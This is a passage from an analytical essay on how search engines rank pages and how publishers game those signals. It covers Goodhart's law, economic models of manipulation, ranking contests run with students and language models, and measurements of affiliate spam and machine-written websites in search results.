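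There is some evidence that the scores measure something users care about. Google compared changes in information satisfaction with how much people used its search engine, and found that they searched more when the score was higher. The relationship was roughly linear over the range studied, though Google's analysts warned that it might not hold for larger changes. Nayak said that users seem to notice improvements subconsciously. But the amount of searching is also a proxy, and bad advice can increase it if, for example, someone buys poor headphones and searches again when they break.

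Raters do worse when a page describes work that they can't see. On a page reviewing twenty pairs of headphones, a rater can check for photographs, a table of measurements, a list of drawbacks and a named reviewer. To find out whether anyone made those measurements, the rater would have to buy the headphones and repeat them. A publisher could buy and photograph one pair and invent the measurements for the other nineteen, or use an image generator for the photographs and not buy any headphones.

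Google publishes the guidelines partly to help publishers, and Nayak called them in effect a specification of what search should be. An honest tester who reads them may realise that readers would like to see the test equipment, but a dishonest one can use them as a list of things to imitate. Keeping them secret would not help for long, because anyone can copy the appearance of pages that rank well.

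### Why engines trust whole sites

Human raters never see most pages, and a new page has no clicks yet. But the search engine usually has some evidence about the site. If a product-testing site's last 500 reviews were good, the next one probably will be too, and waiting a year for evidence about that page alone would be wasteful.

Kim described Google's main measure of quality, which engineers call Q*, as a measure of trustworthiness that depends largely on the site and stays mostly the same from one query to another. PageRank is one of its inputs. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google builds its quality measures mostly from sources other than user data, so fake clicks should have little direct effect on them.

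Kim started Google's page quality team in about 2008, when content farms had become a serious problem. These companies paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of them on each topic. According to Nayak, Google's existing signals, including link counts, weren't enough to deal with content farms. Judging the site as well as the page makes cheap articles less profitable, because the publisher needs a trusted site to publish them on.

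Reputation can also correct results that match the query but are false. Nayak recalled reports that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. The page was on topic, and a reader who believed it would have had no reason to go back to the results. Google changed its systems so that reliable sources came first.

But a well-known site can also rank for subjects it knows little about. Kohn argues that searchers prefer names they recognise, that their clicks raise those sites in the rankings, and that the higher rankings bring more clicks. In 2023 Kohn found Forbes, a business magazine, in prominent positions for testosterone boosters, mattresses and vacuum cleaners for pet hair, and the news channel CNN for body scrubs. These searches were hand-picked and don't establish the cause. Many pages link to Forbes, and those links could have produced the same rankings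 without clicks. Some of its reviewers may well have tested the vacuum cleaners. Whether the rankings came from links or clicks, a small site that tests only vacuum cleaners would be at a disadvantage.

### Borrowing a reputation

If a search engine gives every page on a site credit for the site's reputation, a publisher without a reputation can benefit by putting its pages on a reputable site. A newspaper might let an outside company run a section of product reviews or discount codes and take a share of the income. The section appears under the newspaper's name and web address, although the newspaper's journalists may never have seen the pages.

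The headphones page from earlier earned $40 a month with 500 visitors and $800 with 10,000. If moving it to a newspaper's site makes that difference, its publisher can pay any rent less than $760 a month and still profit. The newspaper gains income at almost no cost, at least until its readers or Google begin to trust it less. Outside material isn't always bad, since a specialist company may know more about headphones than the newsroom does. Kohn says that U.S. News & World Report fills several of its subdomains largely with third-party material, and its readers can't easily tell how carefully anyone checked it. Renting becomes gaming when the page ranks higher because of the newspaper's name but helps readers no more than before.

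A publisher can also buy an expired domain, which may keep the reputation it earned through old links and years of honest work. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, the SEO director of *The Telegraph*, gives an example in Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*. Someone bought London Road Safety's domain and replaced the site with a single page recommending betting sites that GamStop doesn't cover. GamStop is the British scheme that lets people with a gambling problem block themselves from online betting.

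Clarkson-Bennett, who disclaims any expertise in running such schemes, explains how they usually work. The buyer looks for a domain with many good links and no record of penalties, then either puts a new page there or redirects visitors and search engines to another site. To signal the new subject to Google, the buyer adds links with carefully chosen anchor text from other sites they secretly own. They expect the scheme to be short-lived. The London Road Safety case is a single example and can't show how common this is, but it shows why a site's history is a weak guide after a sale. The links to the site were sincere, but the people they described no longer had anything to do with it.

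An author's reputation is even easier to fake, because a publisher can invent it. In November 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews by people who did not seem to exist. One reviewer's portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher removed the articles and said an outside company had supplied them. The case combined a borrowed site with invented authors, so their effect on the pages' rankings, if any, cannot be isolated. Google's spam policies now restrict the abuse of rented sections and expired domains, but a crawler cannot distinguish a false biography from a true one.

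### Harder to fake, or only dearer?

Clicks, human ratings and site reputation give honest publishers an advantage. A good page gets clicks and satisfied readers for free, while its imitator has to pay for them. For example, someone who has tested a pair of headphones already has photographs of them, but an imitator has to stage some. Each new signal therefore raises the imitator's costs more than the tester's.

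But the imitator only has to spend less than honest work would cost. Testing twenty pairs of headphones costs $2,000, not counting the writing. A borrowed pair, an invented reviewer and a few fake visits for a rare query cost far less. Renting a reputation also costs less than building one. A newspaper may have spent a century building its name, but that name can cover thousands of pages, so the owner can rent out sections of the site cheaply to many publishers and still make money.

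Using signals closer to user benefit has therefore mostly made gaming more expensive. A signal would be hard to fake if producing it required the same work as helping the reader, for example if the engine paid a laboratory to repeat a sample of the product tests. No engine could do that for every product, and the signals it can compute for every page depend on what publishers choose to show or on behaviour they can imitate. The extra expense still affects what gets published. Few people would buy an old charity's domain to sell anvils, but a betting site could earn many times the price in one good month.

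## Why does competition for rank make a signal less informative?

A search engine can rank pages well without scoring them accurately. If publishers inflate every score but the better pages stay ahead, searchers still see the best page first. Inflation harms searchers only when it changes the order, which depends on which publishers inflate their scores and by how much.

### Four headphones pages

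Suppose four pages compete to rank for "best headphones", and their value to users can be measured in points. Page A is worth 9 points, B 7, C 4 and D 2. At first each page's score equals its value, so the search engine lists them in that order. Then the publishers learn how to raise their scores. A's owner is busy testing headphones and adds nothing, while B's owner adds 1 point. The owners of C and D have tested very little, so they have time to buy links and stage photographs, which adds 6 points to C's score and 7 to D's.

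| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Points from gaming | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Score | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

C now ranks first. The top score has risen from 9 to 10, so an engineer who watched only the scores would think the results had improved, but the value of the top page has dropped from 9 to 4. D, the worst page, now ties with A. No page's value has changed, but the correlation between value and score has fallen from 1 to −0.39, so a high score is now weak evidence that a page has low value.

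If every page adds 6, the scores become 15, 13, 10 and 8, and the order stays the same. The publishers have wasted their effort, but none can safely stop. If only A's owner stopped gaming, A would fall to third place with 9 points.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure covered by the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only some of these require a dishonest publisher.

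Regressional Goodhart happens even when everyone is honest. A page's score is its value plus some error, so an engine that picks the highest score tends to pick a page whose error raised its score. Suppose value and error vary by the same amount across honest headphone reviews, and both follow a bell curve. A review that scores 4 points above average then has an expected value only 2 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's Law to correct, because anyone who knows the size of the error can adjust for it with Bayes' rule. If every score is equally noisy, the adjustment doesn't change the order, and the top page still has the highest expected value.

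The damage from the error depends on how large the error can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is enormous, which they describe as the tail of the gap. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, while in the strong form it does harm. Long tails make these failures more likely. BM25 limits how much each word can add to a page's score, which keeps its errors small, but PageRank has no such limit, so a large link farm can produce an enormous error.

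Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary pages breaks down for unusual ones. Word counts are a fair guide to the relevance of ordinary pages, but not of a page where every second word is "headphones", or of the "Bill Clinton Sucks" page that Brin and Page complained about. *Embedded Agency* compares this failure to extrapolating beyond the data, and warns that it can happen suddenly.

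In causal Goodhart, whoever uses a measure makes it unreliable by acting on it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. A search engine can make clicks unreliable in the same way. When it promotes a page for its clicks, the page gets more of them because users tend to click higher results, a tendency called position bias.

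Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one form with a story, perhaps a legend, about colonial India. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Search engines reward links by sending visitors to the linked page, and the links to J.C. Penney's dresses from 2,015 pages were similarly created to gain that reward.

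Gaming is adversarial by definition, but *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that it refers to agents while the regressional and extremal kinds are statistical. The objection has some merit, since Manheim and Garrabrant explain that adversaries work by bringing about the other failures. A publisher who stuffs a page with keywords pushes it into the extreme range where word counts mislead, while one who runs a program to click on results sets the measure directly. Knowing that publishers are adversaries doesn't tell an engineer whether they will ruin the order, as in the first version of the four pages, or leave it intact, as in the second.

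### Higher stakes, less information

The two versions differ in whether some publishers are better at gaming than others. The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) builds a theory on this difference. Each person in its model has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can raise their action above that level. Observers see only the resulting action and can't tell how much of it comes from each. As the rewards for a high action increase, observers learn more from it about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

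A follow-up, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), lists web search among its applications. A site's natural action is its relevance to the query, and its gaming ability covers both how cheaply its owner can do SEO and how willing they are to do it. In the simplest version,

score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability

where β is how strongly the engine's ranking responds to the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. This follows if each additional point costs a publisher more than the last. The publisher keeps adding points until the next one would cost more than it brings in, so doubling the reward doubles the number of points added.

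Gaming can do harm even if the worst pages aren't the best at it. Suppose the publishers of A, B, C and D add 1, 6, 6 and 1 points, which are uncorrelated with the pages' values. The scores become 10, 13, 10 and 3, so B takes first place from A, and differences in value account for 54% of the variation in scores, down from 100%. If the reward for ranking doubles while the publishers' honesty and skill stay the same, they add 2, 12, 12 and 2 points, and the scores become 11, 19, 16 and 4. A drops to third, behind a page with less than half its value, and value now accounts for only 22% of the variation.

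When gaming ability is unrelated to value, the share of variation that value accounts for is

variance of value / (variance of value + (m × β)² × variance of gaming ability)

If all publishers are equally good at gaming, as in the case where every page adds 6, the last variance is zero and the share stays at 100% however high the stakes. The formula also fits the history of links, since differences in the ability to fake them didn't show until people had a reason to try.

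More valuable pages can also be the ones that game the signal more. If A, B, C and D added 7, 6, 1 and 0, the scores would be 16, 13, 5 and 2, and the gaps between good and bad pages would be wider than before. Frankel and Kartik point out that Michael Spence's standard 1973 economic model of signalling similarly assumes that better candidates can send a good signal more easily. Under that assumption, an observer who understands the incentives can still sort everyone correctly. Photographs of tested products come closer to meeting this assumption than word counts do.

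When all pages are equally able to raise their scores, their order survives only if the scores have room to rise. Suppose the engine caps every score at 10 and every page can add 6. A, B and C all reach 10, so the engine can't tell them apart. Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides on the follow-up mention a model of this kind, in which information disappears because actions have a limit. BM25's ceiling has this drawback, because any publisher can get close to it by mentioning a word a few times.

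The theory assumes that gaming does nothing for readers and that publishers know how the engine will respond to a higher score. Frankel and Kartik call it deliberately stylised and don't try to measure how much information real search engines lose. (They also use it to work out how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people can manipulate, and recommend less than a naive calculation would.)

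### Raising the bar

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, named after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as pages that deserve the first page of results and pages that don't. In their model, the designer announces the rule, and people then change their measured features if they would gain more from the result than they lose by making the change. The designer tries to choose a rule that will still sort correctly after everyone has reacted.

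Suppose the engine wants to show only pages worth at least 7. A place on the first page is worth $350 to any publisher, and each point of score costs $100 to fake. If the engine admits every page that scores 7, C's owner will pay $300 for 3 more points and get in. The engine can prevent this by raising the bar to 10. A's owner then pays $100 and B's pays $300, and both still come out ahead. C's owner would have to pay $600, which is more than the place is worth, so C stays out. The engine again admits A and B and excludes C, but the two good publishers now have to buy points for places their work used to earn, and a good publisher who refuses to game the score will be left out.

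This works because gaming costs every publisher the same amount and the engine's operator knows that amount. Suppose instead that C's owner already has a link farm and can fake points for $50 each, so C can reach a score of 10 for $300. The operator would have to set the bar above 11 to keep C out, but B's owner can't afford to go past 10.5, so no bar admits B and excludes C. The problem, as in Frankel and Kartik's theory, is that publishers' gaming costs differ for reasons that have nothing to do with their readers.

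### When a rule produces better pages

Publishers can raise a score for measurements by actually measuring headphones, but these models treat everything publishers do to raise their scores as waste. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), work out when a scoring rule will lead people to do real work instead of faking it.

Suppose a search engine scores headphone reviews on their photographs and measurements. A day of real testing earns 3 points for each. A day spent staging photographs earns 5 points for photographs and none for measurements, while a day spent inventing measurements earns 5 for measurements and none for photographs. If the engine counts only photographs, staging them earns more than testing, 5 points to 3. If it counts both equally, testing earns 6 points a day and faking earns 5, so even a publisher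 who doesn't care about readers will test the headphones.

Now suppose better software lets the publisher fake 7 points a day of either kind. Spending half a day on each produces 3.5 points for photographs and 3.5 for measurements, more than a day of testing earns on either signal. No choice of weights for these two signals can then make testing the publisher's best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show more generally that a rule can induce a kind of work only if people can't do as well on every measured feature with less effort. When that condition holds, the rule can be a simple weighted sum.

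The engine's designers need to know how much each activity adds to each signal, and to have signals that rise with testing but not with faking. The model also assumes that publishers respond to the rule exactly as their interests dictate. It is somewhat encouraging for search companies, because a combination of signals can reward honest work even when no single signal does. But the balance can shift toward faking when faking gets cheaper, even if the engine and the honest publishers change nothing.

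### When gaming improves the ranking

Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, reach a more surprising conclusion. They consider only SEO that games the ranking and does nothing for the page, and they find that it can still leave searchers better off. Two sites compete for a single unpaid search result, and the engine scores each of them as

score = quality + α × SEO effort + measurement error

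where α is how effective SEO is. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and the site with the higher score gets the visitors.

Because the search engine measures quality with error, SEO can correct some of its ranking mistakes or add to them. Suppose one site is better by 1 point and the error on each score can be anything up to 1 point in either direction. Without SEO, the better site wins 87.5% of the time. Now suppose both sites do SEO, with α equal to 1, and a visitor is worth twice as much to one of them, which therefore spends more. If that is the better site, Berman and Katona's formulas imply that it adds 0.4 points to its score while its rival adds 0.2, so it wins 92% of the time. If it is the worse site, it adds 0.67 points against 0.33, and the better site wins only 78% of the time. If visitors are worth the same to both, their efforts cancel out.

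Gaming therefore helps when better sites earn more from each visitor and the search engine was already making enough mistakes for gaming to correct. A manufacturer with an excellent product and a high profit margin might fit this pattern. Affiliate pages fit less well because a careless review earns the same commission as a careful one.

Berman and Katona also study what happens when sites can buy an advertisement beside the unpaid result. If both sites can afford the minimum bid, more effective SEO now favours the better site, even when the worse one earns more per visitor. Visitors who land on the worse site see that it is poor, go back and click the advertisement for the better one. The worse site therefore gains nothing from first place and stops paying for SEO. The better site still benefits from first place, because it doesn't have to pay for the clicks it gets through the unpaid result.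 The search engine loses that advertising revenue, which Berman and Katona suggest may explain why search companies oppose SEO so strongly.

This second result depends on visitors being able to judge a site's quality as soon as they arrive and to keep searching with little effort. That is reasonable for someone who wants a particular dress in a particular size. But someone reading headphone reviews can't easily tell that the measurements are invented and so has no reason to look for a better page, which makes first place worth as much to the bad reviewer as to the good one. The model also covers only two sites, one query and one round of competition. It shows that gaming need not make rankings worse, but it does not estimate how often they improve.

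### Students competing for first place

In all of these models publishers know how the ranking works, whereas real publishers can only see which pages rank highly. In 2017 Nimrod Raifer and colleagues analysed this situation with game theory and with competitions in which students edited short documents to rank higher for a query. Under the theory, publishers should imitate documents that had ranked highly for the same query, because those documents are the best available evidence of what the engine rewards. The students tended to imitate them too.

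Competition of this kind can make documents less relevant. Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, ran similar contests for 15 of Raifer's queries, with two students and a bot competing on each. The bot replaced one passage in its document with a passage from a higher-ranked rival, choosing a swap that seemed likely to improve its rank and keep the text coherent. The students' edits reduced relevance, while the bot's did not, and the bot's documents gained more in the rankings. Authors can therefore improve a page's rank without making it less relevant. But the bot did this by copying other people's passages, and if many pages did the same, they would stay relevant but repeat one another.

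If publishers imitate the page in first place, a mistake at the top can spread. Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, tested this by deliberately introducing such a mistake. A hundred students took part in 240 five-round competitions for bonuses to their course grades. Each student saw the previous round's documents in ranked order and could then revise their own document of up to 150 words. In most of the competitions, the researchers wrote the first-ranked document themselves and kept it in first place whatever its score, without the students' knowledge.

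One planted document for the query "barbados" contained the query word but was about two pirates, Sam Lord and Stede Bonnet, and would not have satisfied the searcher, who wanted the island's history. In the 30 competitions with irrelevant leaders like this one, the students' documents became much less relevant over the five rounds, as judged by five independent annotators per document. In the 30 control competitions, which had no planted document, relevance fluctuated but ended close to where it started, so competition alone did little harm there, unlike in the contests with the bot.

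Students also imitated features that had nothing to do with relevance. The example documents they started from averaged 133 words, but when the top-ranked documents averaged 30, students cut their own sharply. When the top-ranked documents omitted the query words, students removed those words too. They knew from their information retrieval course that search engines reward query words, but they trusted the ranking over what they had learned.

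Late in the competitions, students partly corrected themselves and began to restore query words and lengthen their documents. This was probably because the real formula still ordered everyone below first place, and imitation did not improve their rank under it. Similar feedback on the web should also limit how far imitation spreads. But if an engine's own formula ranks a bad page first, it will also raise the rank of pages that imitate it, and the imitators will get no such correction.

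In the four-page example, C takes first place with invented photographs and paid links. If the other publishers can't see the formula, they will study C. B's owner might conclude that readers prefer, or at least the engine rewards, more photographs and fewer measurements, and rewrite a page worth 7 into one worth less. The students' contests model this only on a small scale. They involved no links, clicks or money, and they used relevance to a query as the standard, which is weaker than helping the searcher.

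### Twenty rounds of rewriting

In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with language models so that they could follow many more documents for longer. They took documents from six domains (retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate), with 20 queries per domain and 5 to 10 competing documents per query.

In each round, the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first ranked the documents for each query five times in shuffled order. The researchers' software then measured 25 features of each document, such as its length, headings, quotations and similarity to the query, and found the five that best separated the top tenth from the rest. The top tenth's average values for those five features became the target. Each remaining document had about a 29% chance of being rewritten by GPT-5.4-mini to match the target more closely while keeping its facts. Claude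 Haiku 4.5 graded documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The researchers ran 20 rounds and repeated the whole simulation five times.

They then checked whether documents that fitted the winning profile were also better. The correlation between fit and quality fell over 20 rounds in all six domains. It was weak to begin with, and on average it dropped by more than half, from 0.122 to 0.054. The smallest drop was in books (0.018) and the largest was in general web questions (0.107).

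By round 20 the correlation had fallen everywhere, but not steadily. In news it was higher after round 15 than at the start, and most of the drop came in the last five rounds. In retail it had almost vanished by round 5 and then partly recovered.

Rewriting might weaken the correlation whatever the target, so Gao and colleagues also ran a control with randomly chosen targets. The correlation rose by 0.001 in retail and 0.014 in debate and fell by 0.036 in news, compared with falls of 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 when the targets came from the winners. This is good evidence that chasing the ranking weakened the correlation more than rewriting alone did. However, the control covered only three domains, and in debate it started with a correlation of just 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

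Average document quality barely changed overall, moving from 2.82 to 2.79 across all six domains. It rose in retail, from 3.51 to 3.62, and was practically unchanged in news and debate. It fell slightly in video games and general web questions, and most in books, from 3.02 to 2.84. The documents also didn't become much more alike, despite the "content homogenization" in the project's full name. As with pages A to D, the main loss was in how well the signal indicated quality, rather than in quality itself. Quality stayed steady partly because the rewriting model was instructed to preserve facts and usually did. A separate check of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them. Publishers who invent test results would do more harm than the model did.

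A language model graded the documents for quality, but its grades correlated moderately well (0.58) with those of three people on a sample of 60 documents. The correlation that fell is between quality and how well a document fits five features of the winners, not between quality and rank. The ranking model may have identified good documents using features other than the 25 the software measured.

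All the simulated publishers had the same rewriting tool and paid nothing to use it, so *CHASE* doesn't test Frankel and Kartik's idea that unequal ability to game a signal makes it less informative. These publishers also saw clearly what was winning in every round, while real publishers have to guess from partial and delayed results.

The ranking model stayed fixed for all 20 rounds. A real search company would notice at least some of the changes, retrain its systems and perhaps penalise the most obvious imitators, and publishers would respond in turn. The simulation therefore can't show whether retraining would restore the lost correlation, how long the improvement would last, or whether publishers would give up if the rules kept changing.

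## How much low-value content ranks in practice?

To measure how many low-value pages people find when they search, researchers have to collect results from real search engines and judge the pages, because student contests and simulated publishers can't show this. Checking whether a page helps anyone is slow, so most researchers have instead counted features that software can find on thousands or millions of pages, such as shop links, SEO tools and machine-written text, though none of these makes a page low-value by itself.

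### A year of "best" searches

From August 2022 to September 2023, Bevendorff and colleagues repeatedly saved the top 20 unpaid results for 7,392 product searches. They built each query by putting "best" in front of a product category from one of two public lists. They got Google's results through Startpage, which lets people search Google privately. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study effectively covers two engines.

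The researchers also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages with BM25. ChatNoir searches ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular web pages, and publishers have no reason to game ChatNoir's rankings. The researchers' software counted a page as an affiliate page if at least one link matched the patterns of any of nine large affiliate networks. It counted a page as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "top picks". This rule was correct for 79% of the 200 pages the researchers checked by hand.

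| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir | ClueWeb22 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% | 2.35% |
| Pages classed as reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| Review farms and spam among the most frequent sites | 11 of 45 | 23 of 62 | 28 of 62 | 4 of 30 | not judged |

Affiliate pages were about 12 times as common in Google's results as in ClueWeb22, but most web pages aren't about products at all. ChatNoir answered the same queries and returned 18%, so much of the difference comes from asking for the best of something. Google returned 1.6 times as many affiliate pages as ChatNoir, but it also returned 1.4 times as many reviews, which is what someone typing "best headphones" probably wants. (The paper's abstract says that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but its own figures are below half for every engine.)

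An affiliate link is also weak evidence against a page. Wirecutter, the product-testing section of *The New York Times*, earns commissions, yet Bevendorff and colleagues class it as an authentic review site. To assess quality more directly, two of the researchers sorted the most frequent sites by hand. They called a site a review farm if it published low-effort product lists in large quantities, and spam if its lists seemed to be generated and it had no genuine editorial content. Of the 45 sites from Google's results, only one counted as an authentic review site, and 14 were magazines or newspapers that also review products.

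The two judges agreed on about three quarters of the sites. They mostly disagreed over whether a site was a magazine or a farm, or whether it was a farm or spam, and they settled these cases in the site's favour. They judged each site as a whole and did not test any products, so they would have counted a careful review on a farm as low-value, but not a careless one in a magazine.

### Why shop links increase towards the top

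The average number of affiliate links on a page rose steadily from the twentieth result to the first, with a correlation of −0.99 between rank and links. This correlation is between 20 averages, one for each position, and averaging over so many pages removes nearly all the differences between them, so it does not mean that links almost determine a page's rank. Predicting a page's rank from its features showed much weaker relationships. Predictions based on page length were close to rank 10 for both long and short pages.

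Even a strong correlation between affiliate links and high rankings would not show that the engine rewards the links. Reviews were also more common near the top, and they tend to carry affiliate links. Suppose an engine ignores the links but prefers reviews, so that reviews fill 70% of first places and 50% of twentieth places. If half of all reviews and a tenth of other pages have affiliate links, then 38% of pages in first place have them, compared with 30% in twentieth place. Publishers could also rank higher because they spend their commissions on buying links and hiring SEO consultants. To find out whether an engine rewards affiliate links, someone would have to add them to a random half of a set of similar pages and watch the rankings.

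The finding that higher-ranked pages are more repetitive may partly reflect their length. One of the study's measures divides the number of different words on a page by the total number of words. This ratio falls as almost any text gets longer, because writers keep reusing common words, and the higher-ranked pages were longer. Its correlation with rank was also weaker, at 0.59, and did not hold among the top five results. A second measure, the share of words such as "the" and "of", followed rank much more closely, but readers might not notice a higher share of these words as repetition.

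### What changed during the year

Spam sites rarely lasted long in Google's results. They often disappeared when Google updated its ranking, or within the two weeks that an update usually takes to roll out. A few, such as findthisbest.com, remained through several rounds of data collection. Some had begun as apparently genuine review sites and then switched to thousands of pages of product listings copied from Amazon.

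Bevendorff and colleagues also tracked the number of affiliate links that only the most heavily monetised 5% of pages exceeded. On Google this number fell sharply after September 2022, fell again after an update in February 2023, and dipped slightly in April, but it rose slowly between updates. On Bing it rose until about January 2023 and then fell by almost 70% between February and August, for reasons Microsoft did not explain. By the end of the study, Google's results seemed to contain somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, although the variety of words on the average page had fallen on all three engines.

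The timing suggests that Google's updates removed spam, but Google released at least two relevant updates between the first collection on 24 August 2022 and the second on 26 October, so the timing can't show which update removed what. Some sites may also have vanished because their owners abandoned them. In the last two collections, Google seemed to be ranking some affiliate pages lower, but the record ends on 19 September 2023, too soon to tell whether this lasted.

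### How many results are optimised

*The influence of search engine optimization on Google's results* (Lewandowski, Sünkler and Yagci, 2021) estimates that at least 80% of pages in Google's results use SEO, based on more than 250,000 search results. These pages are probably more optimised than the web as a whole. To identify SEO, the software uses lists of news websites and of SEO agencies' customers, along with signs of SEO in a page's code, according to Lewandowski's slides about the method (2022).

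Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski (2022), in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?*, used a tool that classifies pages by whether they appear to be search-optimised. They applied it to 1,059 Google results for 15 queries about diseases. It labelled 32% of the results optimised, 48% probably optimised and 19% not optimised, and the rest were from Wikipedia. The tool counts a page as optimised if, for example, it uses an SEO plugin or belongs to a news site, and as not optimised if it lacks basics such as a title or a description.

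Schultheiß and colleagues then had 50 laypeople each rate screenshots of two optimised and two non-optimised pages from 0 to 100 on qualities such as trustworthiness, expertise and understandability. Eleven people with experience of assessing health information rated ten pages each. Participants gave the non-optimised pages higher scores for expertise, and the laypeople's ratings did not differ from the experts'. The laypeople's comments about who ran the sites were all positive for the non-optimised pages and mixed for the optimised ones.

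This is some evidence that SEO and quality diverge in medical search. But drug companies are more likely to use SEO than government bodies are, so participants may have been responding to who published a page rather than to any effect of SEO on its quality. The comparison also left out the "probably optimised" pages, which made up almost half of the results. It measured how expert a page seemed, not whether its advice worked.

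### Websites written by machine

Language models have made scaled content much cheaper to produce, so recent studies count machine-written text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites because detectors make too many mistakes on single pages. Its software removes menus and footers from a site's pages, then keeps the English pages with enough ordinary prose that isn't repeated elsewhere on the site. It needs 15 such pages. A free detector called Binoculars scores each page, giving lower scores to text that looks machine-written. A simple classifier then labels the site using nine percentiles of its page scores, from the 10th to the 90th.

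He and Govindan tested the classifier on sites whose origin they knew: 10,000 that the web archive Common Crawl had saved in 2014, before modern language models, and 1,172 copies in which models had replaced the main text. The classifier missed about 15% of the machine-written sites when it had one page per site, and about 1.5% when it had 15. It wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of the older sites, including an online Bible, which detectors tend to mistake for machine output because models have memorised the text. It also rarely flagged sites where a model had only polished human-written text.

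Even a low false-alarm rate matters when few sites are machine-written. If 5% of sites are machine-written, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about a sixth of the sites it flags will be human-written.

He and Govindan classified 7.3% of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl's collections between 2020 and July 2026 as mostly machine-written. The share rose from 2.0% among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022 to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for January to July 2026. The last figure comes from only 2,839 sites and describes new sites, not the whole web.

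The recent fall is probably a detection error. In September 2026, after the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool, He and Govindan made 67 new sites with it, and their classifier missed every one. It also missed all their test sites written by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught all 67 Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

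Researchers sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries between February and August 2025, using the titles of random articles from the advice site wikiHow. The top 20 results led to 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough suitable pages to classify. Of the classified sites, 2,470 (13.6%) were mostly machine-written. At least one of these machine-written sites appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

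Those last percentages make such sites seem more dominant than they were. The 2,470 sites appeared about six times each, or in roughly 15,000 of some 200,000 results (7.5%). But more than two thirds of the sites remained unclassified, so the true share could be much higher. Bing seemed to rank the machine-written sites about the same as the others, at an average position of 11.7 compared with 11.2, though these averages leave out any sites that Bing kept out of the top 20.

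About two thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results had an archived page from before 2023. Some domains had changed purpose, as London Road Safety's did. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites had switched to machine writing. On 883 sites with enough archived pages to compare, the detector Binoculars flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT's release and 65.3% of later pages as machine-written.

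Estimates for the whole web vary widely too. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share at about one in four pages a month later, after correcting for detector errors and the make-up of its sample. Neither estimate measures what people find through search, because search engines may return such pages more or less often than they occur on the web.

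### Machine-written does not mean low-value

Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a page isn't enough to judge its value to readers. A plumber who uses a language model to write an accurate page about repairs and prices helps local customers. The content farms of 2008 paid people to write pages that helped hardly anyone. Service businesses such as plumbers and clinics were the largest group among the machine-written sites that He and Govindan examined, at 36%, while affiliate sites made up only about 10%. They did not check whether the how-to guides gave correct instructions.

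Some of the sites do look worthless. Eighteen of them share one advertising account and hold more than 290,000 posts. Each covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 identical-looking sites are a link farm that uses machine-written articles as cover. They carry no advertisements or affiliate links, but they all link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network through which publishers pay for links.

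Financial incentives give only a rough indication of how common such sites are. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. In Bing's results, the two shares were similar. Machine-written sites were less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%), so they probably depend more on people who visit once. Publishers who don't expect readers to return have less reason to satisfy them, although one visit may be enough for someone who needs to fix a leaking tap.

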